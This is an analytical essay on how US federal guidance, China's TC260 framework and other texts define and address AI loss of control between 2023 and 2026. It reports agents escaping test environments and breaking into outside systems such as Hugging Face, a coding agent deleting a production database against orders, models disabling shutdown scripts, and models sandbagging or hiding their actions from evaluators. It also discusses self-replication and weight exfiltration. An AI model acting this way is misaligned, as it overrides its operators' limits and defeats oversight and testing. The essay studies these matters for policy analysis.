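The definition is also less clear when agents influence one another, as they did in the break-in at Hugging Face. NIST, NSA and CISA don't specify whether another agent can be an "adversarial source". If it can, actions an agent took on another agent's instructions might not count as "uninstructed". The break-in would still qualify as a control incident, because uninstructed actions by a single agent are enough.

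### An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task

An agent can do damage without a hidden plan. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. They conclude that the EU Code's definition covers this case but Bengio and colleagues' 2025 definition doesn't, because people could easily regain control. The 2026 wording also excludes it.

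The October 2026 definition would almost certainly cover the deleted database. It requires significant actions that compromise the operator's limits, but it does not require a particular motive or harm to outsiders. SB 53 would not treat the deletion as a catastrophic risk unless the potential harm were far greater. The deletion would not fit Executive Order 14110's example either, unless the agent had concealed its actions.

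The same applies to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were apparently trying to score well on a test. Ignoring such cases because the agents had no wider aim would be a mistake. An agent that removes a safeguard to finish a task faster still leaves the system without that safeguard, and the operator may not find out why until later.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation", which would include the deleted database, causes limited harm and is relatively easy to contain. They put its upper limit at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can still stop it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

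The three degrees would let officials record small incidents without treating them as catastrophes. But the evidence behind the scale is thin. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to place on it, four of which ended in human extinction. They also used the same economic estimate to rate both how severe a scenario was and how hard it would be to stop, so their graph can't properly represent a program that is almost impossible to remove but does little damage, such as one that spreads to thousands of computers and uses only their spare capacity.

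### A firm that willingly lets AI run it

Suppose a firm's directors let AI agents set prices, hire staff and choose suppliers. The agents follow their instructions, profits rise, and the directors stop reviewing the decisions. After five years, nobody at the firm knows how to do the work without AI.

No agent has taken an uninstructed action, so this isn't a control incident. It doesn't meet SB 53's definition either, because no model has evaded anyone's control. The EU Code's definition probably doesn't apply, because the directors can still switch the agents off, even though doing so would force the firm to stop trading that afternoon.

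Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as "passive" when over-reliance on AI across society undermines human control. They leave this out of their main discussion of loss of control and cover part of it under human autonomy. One study they cite found that clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it for diagnosis. This shows how relying on AI can make people less able to do without it, though not that a society would lose the ability to govern itself.

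*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises that loss of control could also come about gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. One principle of China's Framework 2.0 is that humans should keep final decision-making authority, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). This principle is relevant to the firm, whose directors formally have that authority but no longer use it.

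In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin (2026) argues that much of the literature never establishes what control is, and proposes a definition based on setting and achieving goals. Under this definition, the directors may still be in control if they choose the firm's goals and the agents achieve them. They lose some control if the agents start to decide the firm's purpose. Chin concludes that people can lose control to AI far less capable than superintelligence, and that this has been possible for a long time. The definition helps explain what the firm might lose, but it is too broad for identifying an emergency.

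Rules for AI developers may leave out gradual loss of control partly because a single developer can do little about it. Chin's earlier work treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. In the sudden case, one highly capable system causes the disaster, and the best time to intervene is before anyone finishes building it. The gradual case involves many systems whose abilities people mostly want, so a safety test on one model would not reveal the danger, and most precautions concern how society uses the systems and how displaced workers earn a living.

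### Why few texts name autonomous replication separately

Most official texts treat replication as a possible cause of loss of control rather than a separate risk. The European Commission lists self-replication among the possible sources of loss of control, and includes the ability to self-replicate in its 14 kinds of model capability that could create systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues include "autonomous replication and adaptation" in a table of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking replication and resistance to shutdown as early signs of loss of control.

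Copying is also usually harmless. A company that serves millions of customers runs many copies of its model at once, so a useful definition of autonomous replication has to specify that the copying is unauthorised. Bengio and colleagues' entry omits this condition. It covers a system's ability to "create or maintain copies or variants of itself", which could include making an authorised backup.

Security rules already cover part of these risks. The glossary in a PDF edition of the EU chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines "(self-)exfiltration" as access to or transfer of a model's weights from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. It also lists AI models among possible "insider threats". SB 53 counts unauthorised exfiltration of weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, but does not specify who or what must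 have taken them.

Stolen model weights do nothing until someone, or the model itself, finds a computer to run them on. Of the six texts, only China's Framework 2.0 names both self-replication and the acquisition of outside resources when describing the danger. It also mentions self-awareness and a sudden leap in intelligence, which could make replication seem more remote than it is. Programs can copy themselves without either, as computer worms have done for decades.

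The laboratory evidence is limited but more direct. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. Models tested in 2025 could not reliably complete other steps of autonomous replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Those results are weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable.

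Naming replication separately would give developers a reason to look for copies outside their own servers, which a successful shutdown test would not reveal.

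## Loss of control in US federal guidance, 2023 to 2026

US federal policy on loss of control has become more specific and less binding. In 2023, the Biden administration included a short phrase about evading human control in an executive order, and used it to help decide which companies had to report to the government. In 2026, the Trump administration published a detailed but voluntary guide to control incidents. Between those dates, the Trump administration revoked Biden's order and dropped "safety" from the name of NIST's testing centre, though much of the testing continued.

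### The duty to report under Executive Order 14110

The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, included loss of control in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The definition listed the evasion of human control as one of three dangers to national security, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Loss of control was not among the harms listed at the start of the order as ones that irresponsible use of AI could make worse, which ranged from fraud and discrimination to risks to national security.

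A model met this definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The order covered such models because people could often train these safeguards away for a few hundred dollars, Paul Scharre explained in comments published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023).

The order placed duties on companies only indirectly. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, as the law firm Covington (2023) explained. The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, those results had to include any tests of a model's potential for "self-replication or propagation".

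This is the closest a binding federal rule has come to addressing autonomous replication, but it covered only tests that a company had chosen to run. It did not require developers to test whether their models could copy themselves, or to stop work after reporting an alarming result.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that limit. The duty also covered plans, so developers had to report training runs above the limit before starting them. For models trained mainly on biological data, the limit was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The administration did not lower the limit for models that might evade control. Covington expected the duty not to affect most AI systems but warned that the government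 could widen it.

The reporting duty lasted less than a year, from 28 January 2024, when the 90 days ran out, to 20 January 2025, when the order ended. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the institute's testing of models as an attempt to mirror safety institutes abroad. The institute could not compel anyone to hand over a model, but in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

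That November, the institute and its British counterpart published tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. The tests were somewhat relevant to loss of control, because a model that can do an AI engineer's work has some of the skills it would need to run copies of itself. But a model can have those skills without any tendency to resist its operators.

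The institute's guidance covered loss of control in less depth. The July 2024 draft of AI 800-1 deals with people misusing models, so its scope excludes a model that acts against everyone's wishes. NIST's Generative AI Profile, published the same month, omitted loss of control as too speculative.

The most direct instruction came in October 2024, in the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a national security memorandum that Biden's order had called for. The memorandum directed the institute to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to assess, among other things, whether the models could carry out malicious actions autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models. The instruction bound the institute, but testing depended on developers' cooperation.

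Even before the change of president, the federal government addressed loss of control only through a phrase in a definition, a duty to report certain tests, and an instruction to one small institute.

### Revocation and a new name

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He used Executive Order 14148, a list of "initial rescissions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It directed officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order, to suspend or undo any that conflicted with the aim of American dominance in AI, and to write an action plan. It required nothing of companies, and no later order restored the reporting duty.

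In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent new terms to scientists who worked with the institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partners and added a request to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The terms applied to outside members of the institute's research consortium. Members could still do safety research, including studies of how models evade oversight, but scientists who wanted to work with the government now had a good reason to call that research something else.

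In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change the House Science Committee described as a restructuring. Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a cover for regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, so the change did not free companies from any rule. CAISI's new list of tasks gave cyber, biological and chemical risks as examples. Loss of control was not among them, though the list did not exclude it.

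### What the Action Plan removed and kept

On 23 July 2025, the White House released the action plan that Trump had ordered. According to the White House (2025), it contains more than 90 policy actions, grouped under innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted a marked change of tone towards dominance over China.

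One action in America's AI Action Plan was for NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, a law firm's summary arranged by industry, lists this instruction under AI developers. The instruction most clearly applies to Govern 3, a category of outcomes on diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce. It is less clear whether NIST also has to cut the outcome on environmental impact (Measure 2.12), because an AI system can affect the environment without affecting the climate.

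None of the three subjects is an extreme risk. The instruction leaves in place the sentence on stopping when "catastrophic risks are present" and the outcomes on switching systems off. The text of the revision therefore doesn't support the claim that the government abandoned catastrophic risk, although the White House didn't ask for anything to be added.

*America's AI Action Plan* discusses control elsewhere, under a heading on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces a given output, and control is the study of how to keep a system within limits even if its makers can't fully trust it. The White House conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. It asked the defence research agency DARPA to start a programme on all three subjects with CAISI and the National Science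 Foundation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stronger safeguards, described this call for research as "at the heart of" the plan. That overstates its prominence, since it takes up one of about 30 headings. The White House also justified it mainly by the need to use AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Even if the government funds the research for those reasons, a method that stops a military system from exceeding its orders could also stop a company's agent from leaving its test environment.

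National security testing also continued, as described earlier for weapons. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed its tasks under the plan, which included keeping national security evaluations up to date and evaluating Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". AI safety researchers use "alignment" differently, to refer to whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended, which is a central question in loss of control.

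The plan also encouraged developers to publish their models' weights, as McDermott noted. Open weights help outside researchers who study control, but a developer can't switch off copies others have downloaded. The White House did not explain how its support for open weights fit with its interest in control.

### Which duties ended

The table compares the federal measures most relevant to loss of control on either side of the retreat.

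| Measure | Before 20 January 2025 | At the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the largest models | Compulsory | Ended |
| Government tests of new models | By agreement with developers | By agreement, under a new name |
| Guidance on misuse (AI 800-1) | Draft | Still a draft |
| AI RMF | Voluntary | Voluntary, under revision |
| Guidance on loss of control in particular | None | None |

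The reporting duty was the only compulsory measure that was dropped entirely. It was also the hardest to replace, because a government that relies on voluntary testing agreements sees only the models that developers choose to submit. For instance, a company training a powerful model solely for its own research would have had to tell the government about its plans under Biden's order, but an agreement to test models before public release might never apply to it.

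The criticism that the federal government retreated from loss of control is right about obligations and vocabulary but mostly wrong about testing. A new name doesn't change anyone's legal position, but it can influence which researchers apply for jobs and which projects managers propose. Nobody seems to have measured how much the change in vocabulary reduced the government's work on loss of control.

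### Early access to frontier models

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement caused alarm in Washington and Silicon Valley. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that Google, Microsoft and other companies agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

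Under the order, officials were to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and decide when a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models could then choose to give the government early access. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers who took part kept control over when to release their models. According to one of its clauses, the order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

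The Congressional Research Service found that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Biden's order. WilmerHale called the order a meaningful shift from Trump's earlier deregulation and noted that it added classified evaluation by national security agencies to the existing tests. But a developer with something to hide could decline to take part, which Biden's reporting requirement did not allow.

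The June order was mainly about what a person could do with a capable model. It instructed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which helps little when an agent breaks in without being asked. The benchmark is more relevant, because an agent would also need to find and exploit flaws to get out of a test environment. From a high score, the government would know that an agent could probably escape, but not whether it would try.

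### The accord and the renaming order

Within months, several developers had agents that did escape. By the autumn, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from those four companies, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four "layers" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

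1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
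4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The commitment on hacking is effectively a commitment on loss of control, and "alignment" again has its technical meaning. The layers on checking also go beyond what most developers had promised in the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

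A board committee might have made a difference at OpenAI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an internal team or an auditor could have taken such warnings directly to the board.

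However, under the four layers, every finding goes to people inside the company and none goes to the government. Biden's order sent test results to the government but had no provision for anyone inside the company to check them. The accord also creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies being audited will help decide what counts as passing.

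The signatories left open whether the measures should eventually become law. People involved in the accord already disagree about how much remains to be done. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job finished.

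Executive Order 14434, which has the same date, made "Super Intelligence" the government's official term. It directs federal agencies to use the term instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new reports, policy documents, websites and letters. The order does not change laws, regulations or contracts, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. NIST's testing centre became CAISSI, its third name in three years. NIST had updated its programme page by the next day, but one heading still contained the phrase "using AI to enhance productivity".

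The new term, "super intelligence", covers everything in the 2020 legal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of human-defined objectives. It therefore applies to spam filters as well as to powerful systems. This may change, because the order asks Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new legal definition. Congress could use a definition limited to very capable systems to specify which developers a law on loss of control should cover. A broad definition would only rename the field, and Wiley warns that federal terms could then diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

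On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling control incidents, the first federal guidance devoted to the subject. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments in which developers test models.

### The unfinished revision of the AI RMF

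None of this has reached the AI RMF. NIST says on the framework's page that version 1.0 "is being revised", but seems not to have published a new version by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan. Deleting references to three subjects should not take that long, so NIST may be planning wider changes, or staff may have had to work on other tasks from the plan first. In the meantime, organisations are using a text from January 2023 that mentions neither loss of control nor agents that hack.

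On 7 April 2026, NIST released *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for a new profile on the use of AI by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supply. The profile is meant to help operators decide what to require of an AI system and explain those requirements to its developers. At this stage, the profile is a plan with a request for comments and has no publication date.

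Several features Sheh and Stanley want would help people stay in control. They suggest tested guardrails for agents that respond to cyberattacks, fail-safe controllers for robots and vehicles, and optimisation systems that alert human supervisors when conditions worsen. A water company could use such a profile to insist that a pump still stops when the AI running it fails.

The note does not mention loss of control, weapons or replication. It treats AI as equipment that might malfunction inside a plant. If an agent escaped from a developer's test environment and took over the plant from outside, the operator's requirements for AI would not apply to it. The note does stress resistance to hostile inputs, and an operator that followed it might have better defences in general. But the developer is responsible for the precautions that would keep the agent in its test environment, and the profile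 is mainly for operators.

In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting the previous May, where more than 400 people discussed attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions". NIST now expects to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for model developers. It may therefore address loss of control in its permanent cybersecurity guidance before it does so in the AI RMF.

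### Politics, capability and incidents

Politics best explains the retreat of 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day he took office, along with orders on unrelated subjects, so he was very unlikely to be responding to new evidence about AI. The evidence at the time suggested that the risks were growing, since models were improving and several developers were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop weapons.

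The return of loss of control to federal guidance began with rising capability. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, and the order on early access followed in June. Agents broke into Hugging Face a month later, so that incident can't have caused the order or the May workshop, which NIST traces to the previous year's Action Plan.

Capability alone did not persuade the administration to address loss of control. Its June order concentrated on models as tools for hackers. The commitment on unintended hacking and the guidance on control incidents came only after the summer, and Mascellino and Johnson both link them to the companies' disclosures. According to Johnson, many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. Officials could describe the incidents in familiar cybersecurity terms without taking a view on whether AI might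 one day seek power.

It is hard to separate the effect of the models' capabilities on the government's response from the effect of the incidents, because weaker agents could not have broken in. Still, the timing suggests that they influenced different parts of the response. Officials began testing models more closely after seeing what they could do, and began writing about control after agents had done something nobody asked for.

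NIST's earlier work probably also helped it produce ten practices within three months of the Hugging Face break-in. It already had a testing centre with links to developers, long-standing cybersecurity guidelines, and the results of its workshop. An agency that had stopped thinking about incidents in 2025 would have struggled to act so quickly, which is another reason to doubt that the retreat was as extensive as the change of names suggested.

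Every federal measure of 2026 aimed at developers is voluntary, and NPR reports that any regulation would have to come from Congress. That is probably true of a licensing requirement but less clearly true of a reporting requirement, because Biden imposed one by executive order under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Critics doubted that the act gave him that power, and no court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

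## China's framework and loss of control

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee, published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. Since the first version, the framework has warned that AI might copy itself and try to take control from people. US agencies published their first guidance devoted to loss of control in October 2026, two years later.

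TC260 writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan and Singer describe as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC guided work on the framework. China's computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of version 2.0, with help from leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. The CAC's data and technology centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies were involved in version 3.0, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), the announcement on the state news agency Xinhua's website.

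The framework isn't binding. The CAC's announcement of version 2.0, available in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes it as a "technical document" of the committee. But Chinese companies may find it hard to ignore. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick when they supervise a company. Wen also suggested, according to 杭州网's transcript of the interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that companies that follow the framework will earn more trust from customers.

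### The warning in version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. It lists "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" last, under ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. TC260 describes this risk in a single sentence, as AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans".

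The framework ends with a table that matches each risk to countermeasures. The only technical measure it lists for uncontrollable AI is that systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". A power company could use such measures to contain a faulty system, but they would do little about an experimental model that copied itself out of a developer's laboratory.

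None of the ten guidelines for developers mentions replication or shutdown. TC260 instead asks users in key sectors to make sure that AI products "remain subject to human control" and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Version 1.0 therefore gives users more responsibility for keeping control than developers, who know their models best.

TC260's proposal on registration had more potential. Under it, the authorities would register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities "have reached a certain threshold" and require safety protection from design through maintenance. This resembles the reporting duty that the Biden administration imposed in 2023, except that TC260 gave no number for the threshold.

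Version 1.0 was more practical about weapons. TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, build and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It asked developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training and called for better ways to trace what people use AI systems for.

### What version 2.0 changed

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that TC260 added a principle on "trusted application, preventing loss of control" in September 2025. TC260 also rewrote the scenario of uncontrollable AI so that it begins with a sudden leap in intelligence. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) places this scenario in a new category of "derivative" risks, which covers society-wide effects such as lost jobs and pressure on electricity and water supplies.

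In a new appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 first calls for "a human control system" at critical stages, so that people keep the final say over decisions. For "extreme situations", it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", which would cut a system off at once. These measures suit the risk of losing control much better than the emergency controls in version 1.0, because they apply to the AI system itself and not just the sector that uses it. How well they work would depend on what counts as an extreme situation, who decides, and whether the system could disable the controls first.

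TC260 also used "loss of control" in another sense, warning of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". People would still be directing the AI, but governments could no longer limit who knows how to make such weapons. The framework attributes this risk to models being trained on very broad data, which may include basic knowledge about weapons, and to some models being able to look up documents while answering a question (retrieval-augmented generation).

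Sheehan and Singer say this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. Version 1.0 already contained the countermeasure they quote, excluding sensitive weapons data from training, in almost the same words. This filtering would make an attack harder, but it doesn't fully address TC260's own concerns. A developer can filter out a manual on nerve agents, but not all the chemistry needed to make one, and a model trained without the manual could still retrieve it later.

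Emergency stops have a similar weakness, because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights and can't switch off downloaded copies. According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open models. It warned that criminals could use them to train "malicious models" and proposed stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

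### Grading by intelligence, application and scale

Version 2.0 also introduced a scheme for grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grades are meant to help regulators match precautions to risks, and TC260 expects sector regulators to adapt the scheme.

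The scheme suits applications such as medical software better than it suits frontier research. In a hypothetical scoring method, an assessor would score each factor from 1 to 5 and take the average.

| System | Intelligence | Application | Scale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbot used across the country | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Experimental agent inside one laboratory | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

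The chatbot would count as a major risk, while the agent would fall below "considerable". Yet the agent could be more dangerous if it can get out of the laboratory, because its scale would then no longer be 1. The result depends heavily on how assessors combine the factors. An assessor who used the highest score instead of the average would put both systems in the top level, which would protect against the agent but probably overstate the danger from the chatbot.

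Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. SESEC gives its title as "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application". If the final standard covers only applications, as the title suggests, developers may not have to grade powerful models they have trained but not yet put to use.

### Version 3.0 and the incidents of 2026

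TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In the preface, TC260 says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that models have begun to improve themselves, which speeds up their progress. It calls for vigilance about whether people will be able to foresee and control the speed and direction of this progress.

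Version 1.0 treated uncontrollable AI as a future ethical risk. The most important change in version 3.0 is that TC260 also lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" among the flaws of present models, alongside false answers and unreliable safeguards. It warns that a model may break rules to complete a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

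TC260 supports this with industry reports that some models kept working after being ordered to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models also broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. Here TC260 is almost certainly referring to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. None of this behaviour requires self-awareness or a sudden leap in intelligence, but TC260 concludes that it makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust.

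A separate entry covers agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. TC260 warns that in serious cases these agents could cause large cybersecurity incidents without warning. Version 1.0 only covered people using AI to attack computers. An appendix on managing the risks of agents also takes up nine pages in the Chinese text.

TC260 now wants prompt action against risks to "human survival and development". The corresponding list in version 1.0 covered only risks to national security, the public interest and the rights and interests of individuals. It also wants research into shared international norms on catastrophic AI risks, and a system of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always" under human control. China's president, Xi Jinping, had used almost the same words at a conference in Shanghai in July.

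央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, quotes two officials on how China would check on companies. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft version 3.0, said that assessment combines companies' own evaluations, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. If regulators do check frontier models this way, they will learn things that the White House accord lets companies withhold. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged that China still lacks routine expert testing to find contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

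### What binds Chinese developers

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research that found that all of China's binding AI rules emphasize content safety, and concludes that catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy only recently and through non-binding documents. Sheehan and Singer likewise identify control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of binding regulation, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs as secondary concerns. They did not expect version 2.0 to change these priorities.

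A developer can therefore face stricter rules about a chatbot's political answers than about an agent that resists shutdown. A company whose chatbot repeated a banned political slogan would be in trouble with the regulator. But if the company's agent disabled its own shutdown script during an internal test, the company might have departed only from voluntary guidance, unless the agent also leaked data or broke into someone's computer.

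TC260's framework could still become binding through technical standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, the committee released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States does. Some standards were in force within nine months of the plan, but they covered the labelling of AI-generated content, so the quickest results again concerned AI's output rather than human control of AI.

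*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect that November. In the introduction to its English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

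In January 2026, TC260's secretariat asked for comments on *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, a draft guide to using AI safely. Its drafters include Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, but also two large state banks and the data centres of the health and education authorities, which suggests that the guide is mainly about everyday use.

The CAC and other authorities addressed control more directly in their May 2026 guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. They name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and give users the final decision over what an agent does on its own. This is the clearest sign so far that the framework's concern with control is being written into the rules for developers. But a duty to "improve" these abilities is hard to enforce without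 a standard for how good they must be.

A comprehensive law could set such a standard. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. A year earlier, Geopolitechs had observed that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI.

### Concern, diplomacy or the Party's control

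Some Chinese experts present the framework's warnings as a serious policy concern. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0 because it brought existential risks into policy. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, saw a "major leap" from preventing individual risks to keeping AI under human control. The CAC published Wang's commentary on its website, so the commentary shows how the regulator wants people to read the framework but isn't an independent assessment.

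Another possibility is that TC260 wrote the warnings largely for foreign governments. The framework implements China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and each version has an official English text. Sheehan and Singer rejected this explanation for version 2.0. TC260 released that version at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, where China presented a different AI initiative. The framework had also led to domestic standards by then.

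Version 3.0 made the case for diplomacy somewhat stronger. TC260 names the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes, as a platform for joint governance. It also lists export controls by "individual countries" as a threat to the safety of the AI supply chain, as it did in 2024. The day before the release, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced US models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Some officials' concern about dangerous AI may therefore be mainly about American AI.

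The Communist Party also has its own reasons to fear AI escaping what Sheehan and Singer call "human—and therefore the party's—control". The party censors chatbots, so it would probably dislike any powerful system that ignores instructions, whatever its views on human extinction. But this motive doesn't explain all of version 3.0, in which TC260 describes in detail cases that pose no threat to censorship, such as a model disabling its shutdown script to finish a harmless task.

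Geopolitechs argues that the CAC uses the annual updates to stay influential in AI policy without passing new laws. If so, the CAC has another reason to keep adding risks, including some it has no immediate plans to regulate.

These motives can all operate at once, and the published texts can't show how much each one matters. Better evidence would be how much China is prepared to give up for control, which so far seems to be little. TC260 calls innovation the top priority in version 3.0, and Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both words and practice. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That would explain why they plan for loss of control but don't slow down because of it. The concern is probably real, but it hasn't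 yet required developers to give up much.

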